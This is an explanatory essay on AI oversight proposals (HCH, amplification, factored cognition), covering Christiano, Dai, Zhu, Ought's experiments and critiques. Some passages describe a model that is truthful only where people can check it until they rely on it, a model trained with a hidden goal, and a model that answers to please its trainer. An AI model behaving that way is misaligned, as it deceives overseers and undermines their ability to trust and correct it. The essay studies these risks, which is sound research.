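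A program that simulates the physical world is harder. In Christiano's extreme example, the program simulates a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. The workers can test the physics in the same way as the rule about Bob's eyes, and then run the simulation themselves. But the result is a list of where the atoms are. To learn from it whether Alice is annoyed with Bob, the workers need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a proposed correspondence between parts of the computation and facts that people can state. One such hypothesis might be that Alice is frowning whenever certain atoms are arranged in a certain way. The workers can have some confidence in it if it explains things they already know, such as how Alice looked when somebody was watching her.

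Christiano hoped that finding a bridging hypothesis would not be much harder than finding the simulation. The simulation had to answer questions about people to do well in training, so it must already contain part of the correspondence. This is reasonable for the kinds of question that came up in training. But if those questions were all about whether Alice would leave the room, the simulation needed a way to get from atoms to open doors, not from atoms to moods.

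Some computations deserve trust without a long track record. A model might design a new method of reasoning and start using it with hardly any tests, as programmers often do with code they have good reason to think will work. In this case, Christiano would have the tree first learn everything the model knows, including why it expects the new method to work. The tree can then use that knowledge to understand the method, and repeat the process if the method designs another one. He was tentatively optimistic about such chains, but much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", where there may be no designer and no reasons to learn.

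### Alien reasoning with three rows

Christiano's example of an opaque computation is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a square table of numbers, a matrix, and takes its forecast from one of the entries. Each row and its matching column stand for the same claim, but nothing labels which claim it is. If the entries were probabilities, the number in one claim's row and another's column would be the probability that both claims are true.

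A matrix with three rows shows how this works. The first row represents something certain, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The second represents X₀, the claim that the market will rise today, whose probability *p* is unknown. The third represents X₂, a claim that implies X₀ and has a probability *q* of 0.8 based on the day's news.

| | Certain truth | X₀ (market rises) | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain truth | 1 | *p* | 0.8 |
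| X₀ (market rises) | *p* | *p* | 0.8 |
| X₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The entry for X₀ and X₂ is 0.8 because X₀ is true whenever X₂ is, so the probability of both is the probability of X₂. The matrix must also give every weighted sum of the facts a nonnegative average square, as all real probabilities do. This condition allows any *p* from 0.8 to 1.

To choose between these values, the program makes the determinant of the matrix as large as possible. (Christiano's program maximizes the logarithm of the determinant, which leads to the same choice.) For this matrix the determinant is

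*q*(1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*).

With *q* = 0.8, it equals 0.006 when *p* is 0.85, 0.008 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.006 when *p* is 0.95. The maximum is always at *p* = (1 + *q*)/2, so the program forecasts a rise with a probability of 0.9.

With only three rows, we can see why this is a sensible guess. The day can go three ways: X₂ is true and the market rises, the market rises without X₂, or neither happens. These have probabilities *q*, *p* − *q* and 1 − *p*, and the determinant is their product. The news fixes the probability of X₂ at 0.8 but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.2 between the other two outcomes. The product is largest when the program divides it equally.

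Christiano chose this method because there is roughly this kind of argument for it, but he didn't think the tree could count on finding one. Explaining why a method works may be much harder than finding the method by search, and an explanation that people can follow may be much longer than the method. He also doubted that every good way of reasoning has such an explanation. Without one, the workers would have only the program's record to rely on.

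Suppose the program has forecast 0.9 on a thousand past days and the market rose on about 900 of them. This is good evidence that the market has about a 90% chance of rising when the program forecasts 0.9, and the workers can rely on the forecast without knowing anything about determinants. But the track record doesn't tell them what X₂ is. They can see from the matrix that X₂ implies a rise and has a probability of 0.8, but many facts might fit that description. The news might show that a large fund is secretly buying shares, or that a bank is about to announce record profits. The forecast is equally good in either case, but an overseer who wants to catch illegal trading needs to know which it is.

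A bridging hypothesis for this program would assign a meaning to each row. If X₂ means that the fund is buying, the fund should turn out to have been buying on about 80% of the days when X₂'s entry was 0.8. If its purchases never become public, nobody can check this, and the evidence has to be less direct. For example, the hypothesis would explain why the entry for X₀ and X₂ always equals the entry for X₂ alone, since heavy buying pushes the market up.

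Christiano suggests that a good hypothesis would win because it explains both the odd constraints that the program places on its matrix and the accuracy of the forecasts. The forecasts would be accurate because the matrix describes the real world. In this kind of reasoning, a claim's starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it. Suppose it took 30 bits to explain the constraints and 30 more to explain the accuracy, but only 40 bits to state one hypothesis that explains both. That hypothesis would start out about a million times more probable than the two separate explanations together.

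The workers still have to find which fact each row represents. Even with the correct list of facts for a matrix with 20 rows, there would be 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match facts to rows. The constraints would quickly rule out most of these, and Christiano hoped the search would be about as hard as finding the program had been. But he called the discussion speculative and had no formal theory of reasoning that applied to it. There is also less reason for his hope here than there was for the simulated room, because training rewarded the program only for its forecast, and nothing in training pushed the other rows to correspond to facts that people have words for.

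### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Alex Zhu doubted that HCH could do this even for mathematics. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), he pointed to Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his insights to a goddess. If HCH is ascription universal, it should match an AI theorem prover that thinks the way Ramanujan did. Zhu saw no reason why splitting reasoning into explicit verbal steps should reproduce the intuitions behind those results.

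His example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested expression that gave the solution for streets of every length. When his friend Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

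The puzzle itself splits into steps quite easily. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and the numbers to its right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If *m* = 2*n* + 1 and *y* = 2*x*, this becomes

*m*² − 2*y*² = 1,

a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, which produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other fraction in this list, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is slightly too short. The next solution, 577/408, gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, and the numbers on each side of house 204 do add up to 20,706.

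A commenter on Zhu's post argued that Ramanujan's answer could be explained. An experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the puzzle leads to Pell's equation, and would then think of continued fractions almost instantly. Ramanujan had worked with them for years. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes that every one was the result of work. Ramanujan had even written down the fact behind his famous remark, that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways, years before he made it.

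This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help the tree much. A worker with 15 minutes lacks the familiarity that builds up over thousands of hours, which a network gets from training. A tree can solve the street puzzle if its workers know about Pell's equation. Otherwise they would have to rediscover it, much as workers who didn't know quantum mechanics would have had to invent it to predict a property of a molecule.

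Zhu agreed that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. But as far as he knew, nobody since had learned to reason in Ramanujan's style, even after a century of checking those results. His challenge depends on whether universality requires the tree to have the intuition or only to know the conclusions it leads to. He assumed that the tree must have the intuition, but said he might be wrong.

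### What it costs to take a model apart

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover. Workers would study how it works, figure out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. Dai found this plausible but could not see why it should be quick. The prover's algorithms might be convoluted, and understanding them might take new theory. For instance, the prover might choose which proofs to try by approximately solving the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The workers would then need a good theory of logical uncertainty to recognise what the prover was doing.

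Christiano had assumed that the tree would need only a constant multiple of the computation it had to match. If the multiple is 10, the tree gets ten million steps to match a computation of one million. But if the work of understanding a computation grows with the square of its size, the tree needs a trillion steps, and the shortfall grows with the size of the model. Dai thought the work might grow faster than any fixed power of the size.

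One way to stay within the budget would be to reject every model the tree can't understand in time. Dai mentioned this weaker plan but didn't think it was what Christiano was arguing for. Rejecting those models would avoid the risk of using them, but if the most capable models are also the hardest to understand, it would rule out the ones people most want to use.

Dai also argued that if the overseer has to understand everything the model learns, then training the model is a roundabout way for her to write a program, by nudging it from a random starting point toward something she understands. There are more efficient ways to write programs. And if programs that people write and understand could compete with trained networks, nobody would bother to train networks. So a safe method that amounts to slow programming is unlikely to keep up with ordinary machine learning.

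When Dai asked what was wrong with this picture, Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know what facts the model knows, a weaker requirement than understanding everything it does. His example was linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. He thought it probably doesn't know anything you don't, yet running it is a lot easier than working out the best line by hand. So someone can know everything a trained model knows even if she couldn't have written the model herself.

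For Ramanujan, this means the tree doesn't need his intuition. Christiano said that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If the theorem prover's guesses keep turning out to have proofs, the tree can check how often that has happened and rely on the next guess accordingly. It has to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts that nobody can test against that track record. Christiano later called such facts inaccessible information.

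He thought ordinary statistical reasoning could sometimes cover these too. If every statement of the prover's that people have checked was true, the simplest explanation may be that it makes true statements, including about things they can't check. Dai answered that the evidence fits equally well with the prover making true statements only where people can check them. Further checks can't help, because every check would succeed under either explanation. If the workers start out thinking the simpler explanation is twice as likely as the other, they will still think so after a million successful checks, and can be at most 67% sure of it even if they rule out everything else. Dai thought such confidence was far too low for a scheme that would have to rely on it many times.

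Christiano questioned whether the odds would be that close. He also said that a model whose statements are true only where people can check them is probably not catastrophic unless it is trying to push the system off course. It might do that if it had its own goals and was telling the truth only until people relied on it. Its record would then be perfect up to the point where it mattered, and to dominate it the tree would have to know what was going on inside the model. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden goal shows that a model's internals can contain evidence that its answers leave out.

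Christiano's reply works well against the claim that the overseer must be able to do everything the model can, but it is less convincing about how much work the tree would have to do. In the case he considers dangerous, the tree has to find out what an opaque computation knows beyond its tested answers, which requires bridging hypotheses. He hoped that finding them would take little work, while Dai expected it to take a lot, and neither had a way to estimate how much.

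### A proof that people can check but not yet explain

An AI theorem prover was an imaginary case in 2019. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the early approach, and described Claude as far ahead by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

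It took about a day to establish that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they can never accept a false one. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the entire proof.

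Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the result depends on 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations, and that a checker found no error in any of them. The checker needs only a declaration and the earlier ones it refers to, so nobody has to see the whole argument or know why it takes the route it does. Zhu was right that explicit steps are enough to verify the work of a mathematician whose insights nobody shares.

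Unlike checking the proof, finding it required Claude to decide which of countless possible steps to take, and the checkers can't show how it did that. For example, Claude amazed Alpöge by suggesting repeating a construction called a theta lift √X times when adding up a quantity over the primes and their powers up to some number X. The Lean code proves that the argument works, but it would do so wherever the suggestion had come from. A tree of people with 15 minutes each could have carried out the checks, given enough of them, but this isn't evidence that it would have found the proof.

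Christiano would not require the tree to know everything the model knows. A tree that has the proof knows that the hypothesis is true, for reasons at least as good as the model's. The tree would have to do more to account for the hunches that Claude didn't turn into proofs, such as which other conjectures are probably true or which approaches are likely to fail. People can judge these hunches by how earlier ones turned out, as long as somebody eventually settles the questions. Mathematics makes this unusually easy for an overseer. In mathematics, people could also state exactly what they wanted to know in a few lines, and they had to read only those lines carefully. But no one can write a similar statement that a model is hiding nothing important.

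Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and they hoped a proof would also bring new ideas they could use elsewhere. Four days after the release, Understanding AI reported that the proof was too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it had brought any. Alpöge acknowledged releasing a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

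On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of check. An explanation that people can follow is taking longer to write. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, but it doesn't fully prove any of those claims and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. Lean can check whether the steps in such a guide are valid, but not whether a mathematician who reads it will understand why the proof works.

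## 2018 to 2022: Ought's experiments with people, and explanations of the results

Neither Dai nor Christiano could measure how much work a tree would need to recover what a model knows. Ought tested the more basic question of whether people can solve an ordinary problem when each sees only a small part of it or works on it only briefly. From 2018 to early 2020 it tried this with reading questions, programming puzzles and claims about reviews, without using any trained models.

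### Reading questions in Mosaic

By July 2018, Ought (2018) had built a first version of Mosaic, a web app in which people answer questions by asking each other subquestions. Later that year, Ought used it to run seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds in a workspace, far less than the 15 minutes in Stuhlmüller's thought experiment.

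Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least an hour or two this way. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished just a few of the questions they tried.

Ought thought the time limit was partly to blame, because it made people rush. Ought now preferred to limit how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters each. It also introduced oracles, people with unlimited time and all the background information. An oracle directly answered any subquestion that people could clearly have split further, so that the other workers could spend their time on the parts where splitting might fail.

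Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But even their results so far had required practice on this particular kind of question, and Ought suspected that it had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

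Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a looser experiment for Ought, called Relay. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before somebody else took over. Relay tested the effect of short turns without isolating the programmers, who could all see the whole puzzle and did not have to split it up.

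By Ought's count, 98 programmers signed up and took 281 turns at 40 puzzles, solving four. The result is less bad than it sounds, because many puzzles got less time in total than one person might have needed. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The 281 turns add up to about 47 hours, an average of 70 minutes per puzzle, but 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five turns. Some of the programmers also could not have solved the puzzles alone.

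The results on individual puzzles are more informative. One puzzle about prime numbers required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other puzzles, players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needed the whole turn to read what others had tried.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the program in ten minutes, which is difficult.

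Goldhaber concluded little about factored cognition. The groups had found the puzzles hard, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the puzzles, the teams or the software.

### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing an answer by splitting the question required extremely large trees of sub-questions for any interesting task. Judging is often easier, as with a Sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. And if an expert or a trained network can already give good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability with a tree.

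Ought thus shifted its focus from reproducing knowledge to checking it, and conceded some of what Dai had argued about translation. A tree that can't translate may still be useful if it can be used to distinguish good translations from bad ones. Ought still expected finished systems to both produce and check answers.

The new experiments began as a game. A judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask both experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge decided which expert's answer was honest, and could ask further questions. The experts could mislead the judges in any way they liked, except by misquoting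 the review.

Ought had hoped that people would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for this game or for album reviews. The trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a decision on the original question. Ought had the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, as in debate, so that games would finish. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

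### One step of an argument at a time

Ought (2020) replaced the game with finished arguments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, which could be true or false as long as she was at least 90% sure which it was. She supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

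Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step each. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Arguments averaged about four steps, and seven or eight judges assessed each step.

For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone, or the claim with a few quotes and no subclaims. These were the results:

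| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Argument with subclaims, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they are. The judges who saw only the claim were guessing, yet a pass mark chosen this way still made them right 55% of the time. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that dividing an argument into more steps helps.

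The pass mark in the last row was also unusual. In effect, the method rejected a claim if any judge of any step put that step's probability of being true below about 23%. Ought also tried a more ordinary rule, which accepted a claim only if roughly three quarters of the judges of each step thought that step more likely true than false. Under this rule, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had made the claim false on purpose.

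Ought looked into what had gone wrong. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer was mocking immature adults, as other parts of the review made clear. One part, for example, mentioned that one of them had graduated from college. But these clues were scattered, and the second expert had only 200 characters for quotes.

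Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that nothing in the argument linked the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because she could only quote the review, and no quote can show that something is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

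Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections of true claims. For example, one review describes a woman who has to deal with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole leaves a positive impression. Ought expected larger trees to handle such evidence better, but did not test this.

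### What the tests can show about opaque intuition

The experiments provide little evidence about whether a tree can reach what a network knows. Every worker drew on a lifetime of experience with language. A judge who reads the word "brats" knows that it is an insult, whereas the workers in Christiano's plan for translation might have to infer this from a database. The trees were also tiny compared with the billion questions that translating one sentence could require. No task depended on anything that only a network knew. The experts knew more than the judges only because they had read a page of text, and they could quote it.

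The review of the film about the unlucky woman is the closest case to a network's opaque intuition, because its readers got an impression that no short quote could convey. A network's intuition should be even harder to convey, since there may be no text behind it to quote. But even this comparison is weak evidence, because experts' mistakes in writing the claims and arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections.

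Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, defended Ought's choice of tasks. He did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks, such as automating some of the splitting. He thought Ought was looking for tasks where success would help make a case for safe AI, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

Shah's argument is a good defence of the textbook exercise that Stuhlmüller had proposed in 2018. It is less convincing for the experiments that Ought ran, because solving an SAT question in two hours would not have done much for the case for safety. The experiments also mostly didn't succeed, and if failure on these tasks doesn't count against factored cognition, Ought could learn much about the idea only from successes.

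Ought described a similar difficulty in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method was at fault. Its findings "seemed brittle" and unlikely to hold in real use.

By then Ought had turned to other work. The dated posts in LessWrong's *Ought* show it moving to forecasting in November 2020 and to a research assistant based on a language model a month later. The assistant became Elicit, which helps researchers find academic papers and ask questions about them. In September 2022, Ought was splitting up reasoning tasks using language models instead of people. Dai later commented on a post in which Owain Evans had announced the results on film reviews, asking what had happened to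 the experiments and what this implied for factored cognition, but nobody replied.

### Thoughts as learned units

Rafael Harth wrote a series of posts about why splitting might fail, beginning with the nature of intuition. Harth argues in *Intuition* that there is only one way of thinking, although people often consider intuition separate from conscious reasoning, and that people never see how their brains do it. Someone who catches a ball has no idea how her brain worked out where it would land. We call a result intuitive only when we can't justify it afterwards. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true may put this down to intuition until she finds a proof. She will then cite the proof, although it can't be why she first believed the conjecture.

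Harth uses "primitive" for anything the brain can do in a single step of this kind. Most people have a primitive for 8 × 5. Harth had none for 12 × 17, but a primitive led him to an easier problem, 10 × 17, which is 170. He then thought of 2 × 17, which is 34, and added the two to get 204. On this view, people already split problems up in ordinary thinking, and they do the splitting by intuition too.

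A tree can use the primitives its workers already have, but it can't split them further. It also can't do much to create new ones, because people usually develop primitives from more examples than any worker has time to see. Expert workers give the tree better primitives to start with, but Harth thinks it can't add many more.

One reader replied that the real mystery is why people can observe any of their thoughts. It is far easier to build a network that classifies images than one that also explains how it does so, just as an eagle can fly without knowing how. This may well be true, but it makes factored cognition harder, because it suggests that most knowledge comes without an explanation.

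Distillation is a better reply, because a model that learns to answer in one step what used to take a tree has gained a new primitive in Harth's sense. In a later discussion, a commenter made the related point that the workers near the top of the tree are models from later rounds and can be much more capable than the people the process started with. But the model gets its primitives by copying answers that a tree has already worked out. If a skill comes only from seeing many examples, and no tree can work out even its simplest answers, the model can't learn it this way.

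### An hour or a hundred years

Harth then compared a worker in HCH who has one hour with a person who can think about the same problem for a hundred years. Both of them split the problem into questions. The person with a century can revise her questions millions of times as she learns, while the worker has time for only a few. Harth suggests that people ask better questions as they understand more, so that each answer adds a fraction *c* of what they already understand. If understanding starts at 1, then after *t* questions it is

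(1 + *c*)ᵗ.

Suppose the worker has time for 20 questions and gets excellent answers from the rest of the tree, so that *c* is 0.5. Her understanding grows to about 3,300. Suppose the other person can spend at most a minute on each question, and so gains only a thousandth as much from it. She reaches the same level after about 16,200 questions, which take her 270 hours, and still has nearly all of the hundred years left.

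A worker could try to catch up by asking other workers which questions to ask, as Stuhlmüller had recommended. Harth doubts that this would help much, because people find good questions by first answering worse ones. Finding the best questions may therefore be about as hard as solving the problem. Two of his own early posts answered questions that turned out not to be useful, which he realised only by writing them.

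The limit of 20 questions is less firm than Harth's model suggests. Ought had proposed handing the half-finished workspace to a new person whenever an answer came back, and such a chain of people can ask as many questions as it needs. The chain is instead limited by how much of one person's understanding the next can get from her notes. Harth treats this as a separate problem, because everything that passes between workers has to go through text. Relay comes closest to testing such a chain, and its players struggled with this problem. They inherited long documents that took most of a turn to read, and 41 of them in a row left the same bug in place.

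Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would not show anything like a tree of people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, if each person was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before he wrote the series, he would have said 50% to 60%. He was more hopeful about debate, because a judge only has to follow an argument, not come up with it.

### Relevance that nobody asked about

Splitting also loses something that workers would have noticed without being asked. A commenter on Harth's earlier post *Hiding Complexity* described the brain as a large collection of small routines, each of which does nothing until it detects a particular kind of situation. A programmer may rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac, although this isn't quite true. She can rely on it because one routine detects file paths in the code, which the two systems write differently,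 and others detect windows and buttons or calls to the operating system.

People do the same for each other in meetings. Someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week, and then she says it didn't work. According to the commenter, a worker in factored cognition is like someone who presents a report at the meeting and leaves, so she can't speak up if her knowledge becomes relevant ten minutes later.

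This would explain some of what Ought saw. The judges who considered the claim about high-school activists saw only a few quotes. Someone who had the whole review in mind would have remembered the college graduate as soon as she read the claim, even if nobody asked how old the activists were.

A tree can make up for this by having workers check every pair of notes that other workers have written, to see whether one affects the other. For 1,000 notes, that takes 499,500 questions, and it misses any connection that shows up only when someone considers three notes together. An unlimited tree could check groups of three as well, so the argument does not prove that splitting must fail, but it suggests that a tree would need an enormous number of questions to replace something people do without effort.

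Harth had reached a similar conclusion, but replied that the problem might still be solvable. The commenter agreed, and was only "cautiously pessimistic". Harth later mentioned a version of HCH in which workers can keep going back to the same colleague and refer other workers to her. He thought this would help when a worker lacks context that somebody else in the tree has, but wouldn't address his other objections. Someone would still have to realise that the colleague is worth asking.

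### An infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that anybody who had worked at a company should have expected Ought's results. In August 2022 he published a rant, which he described as deliberately uncharitable, that called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argued that real bureaucracies also divide problems among many people, most of whom want to help, and still do badly because work is hard to coordinate and to divide cleanly. A participant in Relay had told him that people kept repeating each other's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. On at least one puzzle, however, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

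The part of Wentworth's argument most relevant to intuition is about cases where one person has a need and another has the expertise. A business owner has a rough sense of what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. He had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries, but he doesn't think they have found a good general solution.

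An engineer who commented on the post had a similar experience. Ten people can design a more complex device than one person, but people on the engineer's teams had to explain things to each other constantly, until each understood much of what the others were doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. The engineer expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

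Wentworth also argued that well-meaning workers can still pass bad ideas up a tree. A worker far down the tree might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is persuasive enough, each worker above her passes it up, whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more such arguments, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. Christiano meant his very short questions to keep such messages out, but they also give workers less context.

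Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth had not shown that the problems of companies would carry over. People in a company have different interests and are expensive to employ, whereas the workers in HCH are copies of one person, and there can be as many of them as the task requires. Economists explain much of the inefficiency of organisations by conflicts of interest, so most of that inefficiency might disappear without them. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who all wanted the same thing, and that they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where people who trusted each other spent hours every week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging each person for the risks they took. Dai accepted that coordination takes a lot of work, but pointed out that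 HCH has unlimited free labour to do it.

Another commenter observed that companies accomplish things no individual could, often by dividing up the work. Wentworth didn't dispute this. Assembly lines show that people can split some problems very well. But a method for making AI safe has to split every problem that comes up, and a single problem that people can't split may ruin the result.

Shah was more hopeful than Wentworth, although he had predicted before anyone played Relay that it would go badly. He had expected the group to take more than 50 times as long on one hard puzzle as he would need alone. He thought the players could have done much better if they had agreed on a way of working in advance. Elaborate procedures are expensive for a company because it has to train every employee in them, whereas a tree made of copies of one model has to learn them only once. The tree can also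 be far larger than any company. If each worker asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

The argument about size did not persuade Wentworth, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He accepted that copies of a model could learn better procedures than a company can afford to teach. But he said that if the case for factored cognition depended on this, the idea should be more central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. Ought had published its last results from experiments with people two years earlier.

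## 2020 to 2021: the argument that training finds what a tree of humans cannot afford to find

Ought's experiments could not show whether a tree of people can recover what a trained network knows. Christiano's own method depended on the tree being able to do this, but in 2020 he argued that at some point it would fail. His argument was about "inaccessible information", meaning facts that a model uses but that nobody knows how to train it to report.

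His main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. People can train it easily by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But people can't compare that picture with her actual thoughts, so they can't reward the model for describing them correctly.

Christiano considered two ways information can become accessible. One is direct checking, where people test a claim using other information they already have, and even a single test during training is enough. The other is transfer, where the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets some further answers right. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month correctly, for example because it contains an accurate simulation that can run for longer.

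Christiano was unsure that transfer would work even for long-term predictions, and he thought it unlikely to work for Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her words from a representation of her thoughts would need extra machinery to describe that representation, and nothing in its training calls for that. The same problem comes up when a model is trained to predict what a bank statement will show and then asked how much money is really there, or trained to predict whether a machine will break tomorrow and then asked about hidden damage in one of its parts.

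A commenter pointed out that transfer can also produce false answers. Christiano replied that transfer makes information accessible only if the answers are right, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made the weight accessible. The commenter answered that people would have no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious limitation, because an overseer needs a reason to believe an answer, and the answer happening to be right doesn't give her that reason.

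Scientific theories also go beyond what people can observe directly, and often the only argument for them is that they have predicted well. Christiano was not very worried about theories, because they are usually extremely simple. He was much more worried about what people call intuition. Someone may feel that Alice doesn't like her, that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. Her only justification may be that the feeling belongs to a large group of intuitions that have served her well. A worker in a tree can read a short theory and apply it in 15 minutes, but can't do the same with a million small regularities that nobody has written down.

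### Answering to please the trainer

People could try to train the model to talk about Alice's thoughts anyway, by rewarding plausible and consistent answers. Christiano worried that this would reward the model for answering a question like "Is Alice happy?" by predicting which answer the trainer will like best. People's reactions are easy to observe, so a model that is good at predicting people can already do this.

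A weak model would do this badly, but Christiano expected a human-level model to score at least as well this way as by being honest, and sometimes better, because the truth can look slightly wrong to people. Pleasing the trainer may also be simpler to learn, because it takes only one substitution, while an honest model has to learn to translate everything it knows about Alice's mind into words.

Amplification doesn't avoid the problem, because the distilled model never learns to report a fact that the tree doesn't work out. Christiano therefore thought it was not very plausible that amplification or debate alone could keep AI safe as it became more capable. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available. Dai asked whether he had become more pessimistic, and Christiano said he was only trying to identify the hard cases.

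Dai also asked what kind of knowledge the tree would miss. Christiano answered that it would miss knowledge of how good a position an action would leave someone in. This depends on which technologies will turn out to be valuable, what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating that person. A model might estimate these things using internal features whose only justification is that they worked in trial and error.

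He compared an overseer without this knowledge to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up what it doesn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and code quality, and would lose to competitors who could take those things into account. An AI with harmful aims has an advantage because it can pursue any long-term goal that happens to be accessible, such as its total reward over 50 years, whereas people need access to the particular things they care about.

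### The diamond and the camera

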